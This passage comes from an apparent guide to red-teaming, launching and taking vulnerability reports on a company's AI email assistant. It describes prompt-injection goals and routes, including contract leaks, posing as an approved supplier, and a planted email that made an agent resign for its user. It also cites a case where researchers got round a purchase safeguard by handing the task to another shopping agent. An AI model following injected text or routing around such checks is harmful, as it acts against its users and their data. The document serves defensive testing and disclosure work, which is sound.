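1. A script runs 300 different attack messages once each, 20 for every combination of goal and entry point. The testers then run each successful message ten more times to see how reliable it is.
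2. An automated attacker works on each of the 15 combinations separately, with up to 200 tries. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
3. Two testers and a member of the accounts staff attack the assistant by hand for three days, knowing its full design.
4. The script runs 200 ordinary tasks.

The reviewer would then see a table like this one, in which the figures are invented.

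| Attacker's goal | Permitted recipients | Fixed set | Automated attacker, by entry point | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract reaches an outsider | Anyone | 3 of 100 | 4 of 5 | Succeeded on day 1 |
| Contract reaches an outsider | Approved list | 0 of 100 | 0 of 5 | Succeeded on day 3, posing as an approved supplier |
| Unrequested mail to a colleague | Anyone | 6 of 100 | 4 of 5 | Succeeded on day 1 |
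| Unrequested mail to a colleague | Approved list | 5 of 100 | 4 of 5 | Succeeded on day 1 |
| Summary hides a message | Anyone | 9 of 100 | 5 of 5 | Succeeded on day 1 |
| Summary hides a message | Approved list | 8 of 100 | 5 of 5 | Succeeded on day 1 |

The version that can write to anyone completed 184 of the 200 ordinary tasks, and the restricted version completed 171. Most of the difference came from mail to new customers who were not yet on the list.

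The automated attacker got a contract out of the unrestricted assistant through four of the five entry points. The assistant looks fairly safe on the fixed set alone, with three leaks in 100 attempts, but the automated attacker's result matters more to anyone facing a determined attacker.

The zeros for the approved list are weak statistical evidence. No successes in 100 attempts leaves an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, and none in five campaigns leaves one of 45%. The better reason to trust the list is that ordinary code checks the address, whatever the model has read. The testers should therefore spend their time looking for ways around the code, such as a group address that includes an outsider or a colleague's mailbox that forwards everything to a private account. The accounts clerk noticed that a supplier on the list might want a competitor's prices, a risk that no attack set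 would have revealed.

The approved list does not prevent unrequested mail to colleagues or misleading summaries. The differences between the two versions on those goals, such as six successes against five, could easily be due to chance. The risk owner decides whether the company can accept these results.

Above the table, the report should state the model version, the dates, which safeguards were on, and how many tries the automated attacker had. It should also list anything the testers skipped, such as images or messages in other languages.

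### Testing with few staff

A company with one spare engineer can still do useful testing. The engineer should start with the fixed limits, since checking whether the sending code refuses an unknown address takes an hour and needs no skill in writing attacks. AgentDojo and the competition's test kit are public, but the company will have to write its own scenarios.

Building automated attacks no longer takes a research team. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of three published defences and write attacks against them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50% to 60%. The engineer could give a coding assistant the mail assistant's code and standing instructions and let it work overnight. The coding assistant should run against the test copy, in a sandbox that cannot reach real mailboxes. If the engineer also built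 the mail assistant, a colleague should read the results.

Companies also buy scanners, a term vendors use for two kinds of product. One kind runs a library of known attacks against a system and reports which succeeded. It saves companies from maintaining their own attack set and makes it easy to retest after every change. However, it has the same weakness as any fixed set of attacks, and it cannot identify which of a company's files is most valuable, such as a competitor's price list. It may also miss attacks that plant false data without any instruction, such as an invented approval for a refund.

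The other kind is a detector, which reads incoming text and blocks what looks like an injection. Nasr and colleagues' search got past all the detectors they tried, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that three detectors caught at most 52.7% of delayed instructions at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. At a company that receives 3,000 messages a day, that setting would hold back about 30 legitimate ones.

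Vendors' own benchmarks deserve some scepticism. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* follows good practice by testing models on realistic business tasks and using fixed rules to confirm what the agent did. The firm calls it the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model. One page may be older than the other. Before buying, the company should ask whether the product adapts its attacks, how many tries it makes, and whether it can test the assistant with its real tools. The company should also run a detector on a week of its own past mail and count the legitimate messages that the detector blocks.

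## Deciding whether to launch, and recording the risk that remains

According to the test report, testers broke every version of the mail assistant, even the one that could write only to approved recipients. If the company launches only systems its testers have failed to break, it will never launch the assistant.

### Why zero is the wrong pass mark

If a company required zero successful attacks before launch, its teams would probably find a way to report zero. They could test with an old attack set, allow few tries per attack, or end human testing early.

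An attack success rate of zero depends on the strength of the test, as results for Anthropic's browser agent show. The agent reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without the product's extra safeguards. Anthropic then replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, which succeeded against the same model 3.8% of the time.

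Developers do not expect to eliminate the risk either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Pass marks that a system can meet

The company could instead set a maximum attack success rate, such as 1%. This is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant on the same test, but the number means little unless the rule also specifies the attacks and the number of tries. An average can also hide a weakness to one kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed to it directly, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they would with the mail assistant. A rate also counts a misleading summary and a stolen contract equally.

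Limiting the harm that one successful attack can do avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps the refunds. The mail assistant's code could allow only one outgoing message per request, and only to approved addresses. A more deceptive email would not get past such a limit, but somebody has to foresee every route around it.

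Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes how researchers at the security firm Zenity got around OpenAI's safeguards. They got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart. The safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase, so the researchers had it ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, which completed it. A limit is therefore most reliable at the point where the money or data leaves. OpenAI could not set one at Amazon's checkout, which it does not run, but the company can set one at its own mail server.

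The company could also require particular design features, such as confirmation before sending. A reviewer can quickly check whether a feature exists, but the feature may not work well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI measured this as a protection against the agent's own mistakes, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may behave differently. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask before sending email, yet in an OpenAI demonstration a planted email led the agent to resign on behalf of a user who had asked for an out-of-office reply.

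Ordinary code that holds each message until the user clicks does not depend on the model, but it can have its own bugs. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) describes a bug in Anthropic's browser extension that let another extension forge the click that starts a task. The researchers rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 when the user still had to approve reading mail, and 9.6 when the user had switched approval off.

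The company should use all three pass marks for the mail assistant, each for a different purpose. It should reject outright any version that lacks the required features, and use the harm limits to set the worst result it is willing to accept. The success rate is best used to catch any version that does clearly worse than the last one, which should then go back to the engineers.

### Estimating the number of successful attacks

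Suppose the company receives 20,000 outside emails a day and one in 100,000 carries an attack. That is 73 attacks a year among 7.3 million emails. If 1% succeed, the company should expect 0.73 successful attacks a year, or about three every four years. The 1% is optimistic, since the fixed attack set succeeded 3% to 9% of the time against the unrestricted assistant, depending on the goal.

| Attacks | 0.5% succeed | 1% succeed | 3% succeed |
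| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per million emails (7.3 a year) | 0.04 a year | 0.07 a year | 0.2 a year |
| One per 100,000 (73 a year) | 0.4 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| One per 10,000 (730 a year) | 3.7 | 7.3 | 22 |

The attack volume matters as much as the success rate, but the company knows much less about it. Attacks are hard to find in old mail, because a month's mail is 600,000 messages with perhaps six attacks among them. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would leave an analyst about 6,000 to read, and would probably miss some of the six attacks. The company should therefore treat the volume as a guess and check whether its decision would change if the true volume were ten times higher or lower.

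The expected number of successes, 0.73 a year, is also the same whether the attacks succeed independently or together. If the 73 attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 52%. If they are all copies of one text, and 1% of such texts always work while the rest never do, that chance falls to 1%, but if one attack succeeds, all 73 do.

### Removing a power or halving the rate

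To compare possible changes to the assistant, the company needs to estimate the cost of each kind of successful attack. Suppose 53 of the 73 attackers want to steal documents, at a cost of $200,000 per theft, and the other 20 want to send a colleague a false message, at a cost of $30,000 per message. At a 1% success rate, the expected annual loss is $106,000 from theft and $6,000 from false messages.

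Better filters or a better model might halve the success rate, which would halve the loss to $56,000. Removing the power to send mail outside the company would stop the thefts. If all 73 attackers then switched to false messages, which is a cautious assumption, the remaining loss would be $21,900. But employees would have to send their own outside mail, at an assumed cost of $80,000 a year in staff time. An approved list of recipients would keep most of the benefit at an assumed cost of $20,000 a year.

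| Version of the assistant | Yearly cost with 73 attacks | Yearly cost with 730 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can write to anyone | $112,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Can write to anyone, success rate halved | $56,000 | $560,000 |
| Cannot write outside the company | $101,900 | $299,000 |
| Can write to approved recipients only | $41,900 | $239,000 |

At 73 attacks a year, halving the rate is cheaper than removing outside mail altogether, because removing it would lose more in staff time than it would save in prevented thefts. Above about 170 attacks a year, removing outside mail is cheaper. A patient attacker could easily raise the success rate tenfold, which would increase expected losses as much as ten times as many attacks would. The approved list is the cheapest choice in both columns.

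These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the approved list, because they are calculated as if it stopped every theft. One tester got past it by posing as an approved supplier, and it also fails if the assistant's window loads images from the web. Averages are also a poor guide when one theft could ruin the company. If one of the shared files is worth $20 million to a competitor, it is sensible to keep that file out of the assistant's reach, whatever the table shows.

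### The decision record

The chief operating officer, who owns the risk, decides to launch the version with the approved list to a small group. The record of that decision should fit on a page or two so that people read it.

| Entry | What the company writes for the mail assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Launch to 40 employees in marketing and facilities for three months. Accounts staff wait, because their shared files include the supplier contracts. |
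| Evidence seen | The test lead's unedited report, with the model version, the dates and the number of tries. The testers did not try images or other languages. |
| Remaining risk | A stranger's email can make the assistant send a false message to a colleague or leave a message out of a summary. |
| Conditions | Code limits recipients to the approved list. The window shows plain text only. Each message that the assistant sends carries a label. |
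| Exception | Company rules require confirmation before every message. Messages to colleagues are exempt for six weeks. Until then, finance staff confirm any change of bank details by telephone. |
| Risk owner | The COO, by name |
| Grounds for stopping | One confirmed leak, or any message to an address that is not on the list |
| Expiry | Three months after launch, or earlier if a change reopens the review |

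The evidence entry should list what the testers skipped, because the COO may otherwise assume those areas passed. The entry for remaining risk should describe what could still happen, because an executive can't tell from a rating such as "medium" what he is accepting.

An exception waives one rule for one system. It needs a reason, a substitute protection and an end date, which should fall before the risk record expires. Otherwise teams renew exceptions out of habit and stop applying the rule. The risk owner should sign both the launch and its exceptions, so that they see all the waivers together.

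An expiry date works only if something happens on that day. The company's credential service already checks the inventory before renewing the assistant's access, so if the inventory entry includes the expiry date, the assistant stops working unless the COO signs again. This gives the product manager good reason to arrange the retest early.

### Settling a dispute

Suppose the product manager wants to include the accounts department at launch and the head of security objects. They may disagree partly about facts, such as whether the testers used the right permissions. The test lead settles that question, rerunning the test if necessary. The security architect decides which of Meta's three properties the system has. If the product manager and the head of security still disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk, the head of security can block the launch, and the COO can override the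 block in writing.

The COO asked for the assistant, so he is not neutral, and there are some risks he should not be allowed to accept. If the harm would fall mainly outside the departments he runs, for example on customers whose personal data the assistant can read, the head of security should be able to take the dispute to the chief executive before launch.

Neither the product team nor the head of security should be able to get their way by delaying. The system stays off until somebody signs the approval, so the product team can't launch during a disagreement. If the head of security has not given his recommendation within five working days of receiving the test report, the COO decides without it.

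### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic released its browser agent in stages and published attack success rates. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 paying users in August 2025. The company had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the agent in an autonomous mode that skipped most requests for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial websites and some other categories. Before a wider release, it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and get the percentages "much closer to zero", without giving a target figure.

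Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea. He also noted that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode, so the published rate applied to a riskier set-up than most trial users presumably had.

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* attributes the decision partly to better results from the new Claude Opus 4.5. The test had also changed, and now used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* state that the beta reached all paid plans on 18 December.

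General release followed in August 2026. On the stronger test, before any safeguards were added, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 17.6% against Opus 4.5. Anthropic then added probes that scan incoming content and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. With both safeguards in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

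The same announcement casts doubt on the earlier decision. On the stronger test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 let through 16.7% of attacks. The two tests differ in several ways, so the product was not necessarily 16 times worse than Anthropic thought. But a low rate supported a wider release, and stronger attacks then produced a much higher one. A company that uses a rate as its pass mark should expect stronger attacks to raise that rate later.

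Anthropic also used its progress to give the agent more freedom. The classifier now approves actions it classifies as safe, so users no longer have to approve each one. Users can switch off this automatic approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns that "The risk is not zero" and holds users responsible for what the agent does. Administrators can restrict the agent to approved sites. Anthropic strongly advises against using it to access work accounts with sensitive company data, which would rule it out for much of the mail assistant's job.

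### OpenAI's restrictions at launch

OpenAI, by contrast, launched ChatGPT agent to the public in July 2025 despite poor results on the hardest injection tests. The agent can browse, run code and read connected accounts. When attackers tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator, an earlier product running on the o3 model. These figures cover the model alone, without the filters and other protections around it.

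OpenAI compensated by restricting the agent. It turned off the agent's memory and limited the code-running tool to downloading images and certain datasets. It also added a "Watch Mode", which pauses the agent in sensitive places such as an email account when the user looks away. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* links the memory restriction and Watch Mode to data leaks that testers had demonstrated. OpenAI reserved the right to revisit all three restrictions, so they served as launch conditions.

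Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered restrictions of this kind as an option. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that uses fixed rules to switch off features an attacker could use to steal data. The assistant then browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data out. OpenAI also labels some features "Elevated Risk" and will remove a label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI has not said what result would be enough.

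### The case against gates

A review gate delays useful software, and delay alone adds little safety. Under the invented figures above, holding back an unchanged assistant for a month avoids about $9,000 in expected losses. If the assistant saves $30,000 of staff time a month, the company loses about $21,000 by waiting. The delay is worthwhile only if the engineers use it to improve the assistant. If they spend the month building the approved list, the list saves about $5,800 a month compared with the unrestricted version, so the company recovers its loss in under four months. With 730 attacks a year, the month's delay would pay for itself immediately. A gate that regularly delays systems without changing them therefore wastes money. The company can check for this by comparing what teams submitted with what they launched.

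Gates can also turn into paperwork, as might happen at a firm that aimed to be the second least compliant, described in Ren and colleagues' study. Signing a decision record can easily become a formality too. One remedy is for the test lead to pick a signed record every few months and check its conditions on the live system, for example by asking the mail assistant to write to an address that isn't on the list. If the message goes out, the permission to run the system lapses.

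Teams may avoid the pre-launch review. HiddenLayer's figure for unapproved AI tools is consistent with this, but it does not show that reviews caused people to use those tools, since employees also use them at companies with no review. Still, a company can make the approved route easier than the alternative. It could let any team run a pilot with up to 20 people, without a meeting, if the system uses the company's own sending service, its approved list and a plain-text window. Only teams that want more than this would need the full review.

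The most serious objection is that a gate covers only one version on one day. Anthropic's November 2025 results looked good until the company wrote a harder test. The forged-click flaw in its extension came from ordinary code, so measuring the model's resistance to injection would not have found it. An expiry date forces a new test but does nothing about attacks that appear in the second week. Between reviews, the company has to rely on its logs, the power to switch off the sending tool, and outsiders willing to report flaws they find.

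## Opening a channel for outside reports of AI vulnerabilities

Suppose a cleaning contractor emails the facilities department, and the company's AI mail assistant replies with a message quoting a rival's prices. She wants to report it, but the facilities clerk may not understand what happened, the general enquiries mailbox may go unread, and she may fear being accused of hacking. To hear from her, the company has to publish an address for reports, explain which problems it wants to know about, and promise not to punish people for reporting them. Some companies are legally required to offer such a channel. Even without that requirement, this company would benefit from one, because its own tests cover only the attacks its testers thought of.

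### The contact point

Many AI companies publish no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI, drawn from lists kept by the research firm Gartner. Their data run to August 2025. They found no channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% paid for reports through a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and the remaining 21 companies (8%) gave only an email address or something similar. Only 18% of the 264 mentioned AI in their policies. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) repeated the main figures in a conference poster without adding newer data.

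Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. The company can therefore expect its model provider to have a way to receive reports, but should check whether its small booking supplier does before it needs to send one. The study left out companies that merely install a chatbot, so its figures do not describe ordinary deployers.

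The easiest way to publish an address is a security.txt file, a text file kept in a fixed place on a website, where researchers and their software look for it. The standard requires a means of contact and an expiry date, and the file can also link to the full policy. The contact should be a shared mailbox, so that reports don't wait while one person is on holiday. If the expiry date matches the one in the mail assistant's inventory entry, somebody will check both on the same day.

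The mail assistant must not have access to the mailbox that receives vulnerability reports. People who report prompt injections often include the text that worked, so an assistant that summarised the reports would be reading successful attacks. The same risk applies to any AI tool the response team uses to sort reports.

### Defining scope by harm

A policy's scope is the systems and kinds of flaw it covers. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies that mention AI accept or exclude particular kinds of flaw.

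| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Three of the 11 policies that named jailbreaking accepted reports of it (27%), so a change by one company would move the rate by nine points. Most of the 48 companies that mentioned AI did not mention prompt injection. Such an omission does not always mean that a company rejects these reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had fixed one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

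Companies were most consistent about flaws that they defined by the harm done, such as a breach of data access or system integrity, which they accepted in 29 of 32 cases (91%). This is partly to be expected, since few companies would publicly refuse reports of leaked customer data. Defining scope by harm also helps outsiders recognise what to report. The cleaning contractor can tell that she has received someone else's prices even if she has never heard of prompt injection. A definition based on harm would also include the false-data attacks that Choi and colleagues found.

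To explain why they excluded AI flaws, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the flaw could not be reproduced reliably, and two said it could not be patched. For the mail assistant, only lack of impact is a good reason to exclude a flaw, because an unreliable or unpatchable attack can still leak a contract.

### Whether Google accepts prompt injection

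The scope of an AI bug bounty can easily confuse people. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which Kotsovinos and Flynn announced in October 2025, covers attacks including ones that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, and an attacker can do both through prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists these attacks as qualifying, but its statement that "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues" were not in scope is too broad.

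According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an attack that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The second closely resembles the attack on the mail assistant. In August 2026, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, confirmed that the programme covers data theft and harmful actions caused by indirect prompt injection.

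Before October 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or property, as well as injections into tools whose answers led to decisions affecting victims. The rules excluded false or forbidden content that people produced in their own sessions.

Google's rules accepted reports of prompt injection that harmed a victim or Google, whether the injection was direct or indirect. For example, a user who types a prompt that extracts an application's hidden standing instructions is attacking it directly, and Google accepted such a report if the instructions contained sensitive information. SecurityWeek quotes Google's view that a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with content, which Google asks people to report through its products instead.

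### The rules at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI has become more willing to accept reports of prompt injection. Piao and colleagues had listed it among eight companies that sent reports of AI problems to an unpaid side channel, and quoted its argument that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March OpenAI (2026) opened a paid Safety Bug Bounty programme alongside its security programme. The new programme covers text from an attacker that reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. OpenAI sets a minimum success rate for these attacks, so researchers have to document how often an attack works.

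The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties on specific dangers, such as biological risks. It may also pay for flaws outside its list if they lead directly to user harm and have specific remedies. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that a flaw must lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product.

Microsoft made more AI-related policy changes than any other company in Piao and colleagues' study, mostly to how it evaluates reports and sets payments for them, and it publishes a separate severity table for AI systems. But the study put GitHub, which Microsoft owns, in the group with unpaid side channels, so researchers may find different rules within one corporate group. Written rules also don't always show what a company will pay. ThreatCluster reports that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all paid researchers who had hijacked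 the companies' AI agents on GitHub to steal access keys.

Anthropic is the most open of the four to reports about the model itself. It says it seeks reports of safety concerns in its Claude models, and it expanded its bounty programme to reward universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects.

### Rules for testing

Google's 2025 rules told researchers to target only their own accounts, never to try to access other people's data, and to avoid disrupting the service. These rules work for a product that anyone can sign up for, but outsiders can't open an account on the mail assistant. They can test it only by emailing an employee, whose mailbox holds real correspondence.

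The company would do better to let outside researchers attack the test copy it built before launch than to forbid outside testing. If it accepted only problems that people come across by chance, it would learn nothing from skilled researchers who follow the rules. Every hour, a script acting as the employee asks the copy to summarise its inbox. Each researcher can register one outside address as an "approved supplier". A researcher who receives the unique string from one of the invented contracts at that address has proved that the attack worked, without seeing any real data.

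The test copy needs its own credentials and a spending limit, stated as a number in the rules, because researchers may send thousands of messages and the company pays the model provider for each one. Piao and colleagues quote a policy that prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which is hard to follow when nobody knows which actions would cause harm. OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP tools to comply with the terms of the companies that run them. The company should go further and disconnect the booking tool from the test copy, because the company has no right to invite attacks on its supplier's server.

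### Safe harbour

Researchers who attack someone else's system without permission may be breaking the law, even if they mean to help. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour section in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. Mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference. Companies with more developed policies were more likely to include almost every kind of section, and the group that did not mention AI included companies that published little more than an email address. Piao and colleagues also sorted the text mainly by its headings, so they may have missed safe-harbour promises under other headings.

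In a useful promise of legal protection, the company authorises testing within its rules, agrees not to sue or make a criminal complaint over it, and agrees to confirm this if somebody else objects. Telling researchers to obey all laws is no substitute, because they are often unsure whether the law allows the testing. The legal section of Google's 2025 rules required testing not to violate any law but contained no promise of protection, so a researcher would have to look for one elsewhere.

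The company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and it cannot waive the model provider's terms, which may restrict attacks on the model. Before opening the test copy to outsiders, the response lead should ask the provider whether the contract allows it.

Most safe harbours protect people who follow the programme's rules. Someone who comes across a flaw by accident, such as a cleaning contractor, may never have read those rules. Safe harbours should therefore also cover accidental finders, provided that they stop, tell the company and do not use what they saw.

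### Payment

Only 33 bounty programmes in Piao and colleagues' study published what they paid for AI flaws. Of these, twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than for its most severe other flaws.

Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, bonuses can raise this to $30,000. Typical payments are much smaller. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* records just over $50,000 in rewards for more than 140 AI reports in the first year, or about $360 a report. About one in six of those reports led a product team to make a change. By contrast, Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an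 invitation-only event in Tokyo that paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports, or about $5,700 a report. The invited researchers were probably more skilled, and they may have had more help from Google's engineers.

Organisations do not always pay much for reports of severe flaws. ThreatCluster says that Anthropic paid $100 for a report that its GitHub agent could be hijacked, although it rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Researchers who expect so little may not report the next flaw, or may sell it to someone else.

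Payment also attracts weak reports, and AI tools have made it easy to write plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* says that AI-generated reports have become such a burden that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme, temporarily stopped taking submissions. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, says in *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities also rose, by 210% in a year, and prompt injection reports by 540%. HackerOne benefits from growth in this market, and percentages alone do not show how many reports there were.

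A general bounty would be a poor use of money for one internal assistant. The company can instead offer a fixed reward, perhaps $1,000, for a string from one of the invented contracts and an explanation of how the researcher got it. A false report takes almost no effort to reject, because it will not contain a valid string. People who report other problems get a reply and, if they want it, public thanks.

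### Response times and publication

Among policies that mentioned AI, 65% committed the company to a response time, compared with 31% of the others. Piao and colleagues found commitments ranging from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible". Google warned in its 2025 rules that reports of abuse may take more than a week to resolve, because staff have to work out how a real attacker would behave.

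The company should promise only what its response team controls. It could acknowledge each report within two working days, give a first judgement within ten, and send an update every fortnight after that. It should not promise a date for a fix, because the fix may depend on the model provider or on redesigning the assistant. Professional Security reports a warning from the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute (AISI) that companies without sound processes may mishandle the reports they invite. A colleague could test the process by sending an invented report on a Friday evening.

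The policy also has to say when a researcher may publish. A company that demands permanent silence gives people a reason to avoid its channel and post the attack on social media. The company could adopt the 90-day limit that is common for ordinary software and allow earlier publication once a fix is in place. It can ask for more time but should not require it. It should also ask each researcher for permission to send the details to suppliers. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to the model provider or tell researchers which provider to contact. Forwarding suits the mail assistant better because the company does not have to disclose which model it uses.

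### One channel or two

OpenAI runs separate security and safety programmes, and its staff move reports between them when necessary. Google has partly combined the two. It moved AI problems out of its abuse programme into the AI programme, where a single panel checks both the security and abuse reward tables and pays the higher amount. It still keeps content problems separate.

Having several channels can confuse reporters. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

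- researchers often do not know that a channel exists, or which one applies,
- policies disagree about what counts as a flaw, and use incompatible categories,
- forms ask for different information and often omit details that the receiving team needs,
- recipients rarely share reports with other affected companies,
- most forms give no guidance about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

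The forms varied widely. OpenAI's security form required four answers, while one run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA required 18 to 20. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports said this information was essential for setting priorities.

Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. The other answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. They can then download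 the report or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report is in a format that software can read, and the system does not store a copy by default.

The form could save a lot of work for someone who finds an attack that succeeds against models from several companies. Whether it produces more or better reports is still unknown. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the difficulties they reported, but nobody has compared the form's results with those of existing forms. Longpre and colleagues also leave the problem of flaws that pass through a supply chain to future work, and the mail assistant has this problem. A company that merely uses AI may not be on the list of recipients, so it still needs its own address for reports.

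The mail assistant needs only one address for reports, because the response lead handles them all and the contractor should not have to decide whether a leaked price is a security or a safety problem. The company can copy the FLARE-AI form's short list of required questions and accept reports downloaded from that form as attachments.

### Whether to accept jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues quote Google's two main reasons for excluding jailbreaks, which are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. The second is a weak reason for excluding them, because it applies equally to prompt injection, which Google accepts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. They and Google may both be right, since blocking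 one reported technique is far easier than blocking all of them.

The argument about the user's own session is stronger, but it depends on what the model produces. A user who gets a chatbot to swear harms nobody else, but one who gets instructions for making a weapon could harm other people. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that Google should probably reward jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and AISI think bounties for bypassing safeguards could be useful. OpenAI's private campaigns are a compromise, because they pay for the jailbreaks that matter most without inviting everyone to report trivial ones.

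Longpre and colleagues would accept reports of every kind of flaw and sort them afterwards. One argument for this is that companies rarely accept reports of some common harms. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they linked to AI companies, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours shocking content over quietly repaired leaks, so the true gap may be smaller. Another argument is that some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls these coordination problems and advises programmes to decide how to handle AI findings before the number of reports forces them to.

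Accepting every report takes staff time. If the mail assistant's response team received 100 irrelevant reports a year and spent two hours on each, they would take up five weeks of work. A model provider with millions of users could receive far more, which is a good reason to keep content complaints in a separate queue.

A company can resolve much of this disagreement by reading reports without committing to pay for them or fix what they describe. The mail assistant's owner should read every report and pay only for proven leaks. Jailbreaks of the rented model matter little to the company, because only its own employees can type to the assistant, but the response lead should forward them to the model provider, which may care a great deal about them.

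### A scope statement for the mail assistant

The company could publish the following statement and link to it from its security.txt file.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| What this covers | Our staff use an AI assistant that reads their email and can send messages. We want to hear about problems with it. You do not need to know how it works or what the problem is called. |
| Please report | Anything that lets a message from one person make the assistant reveal information, send something that the employee did not ask for, or hide or misreport another message. This includes messages that contain only false information. Tell us even if it happened once and you cannot repeat it. |
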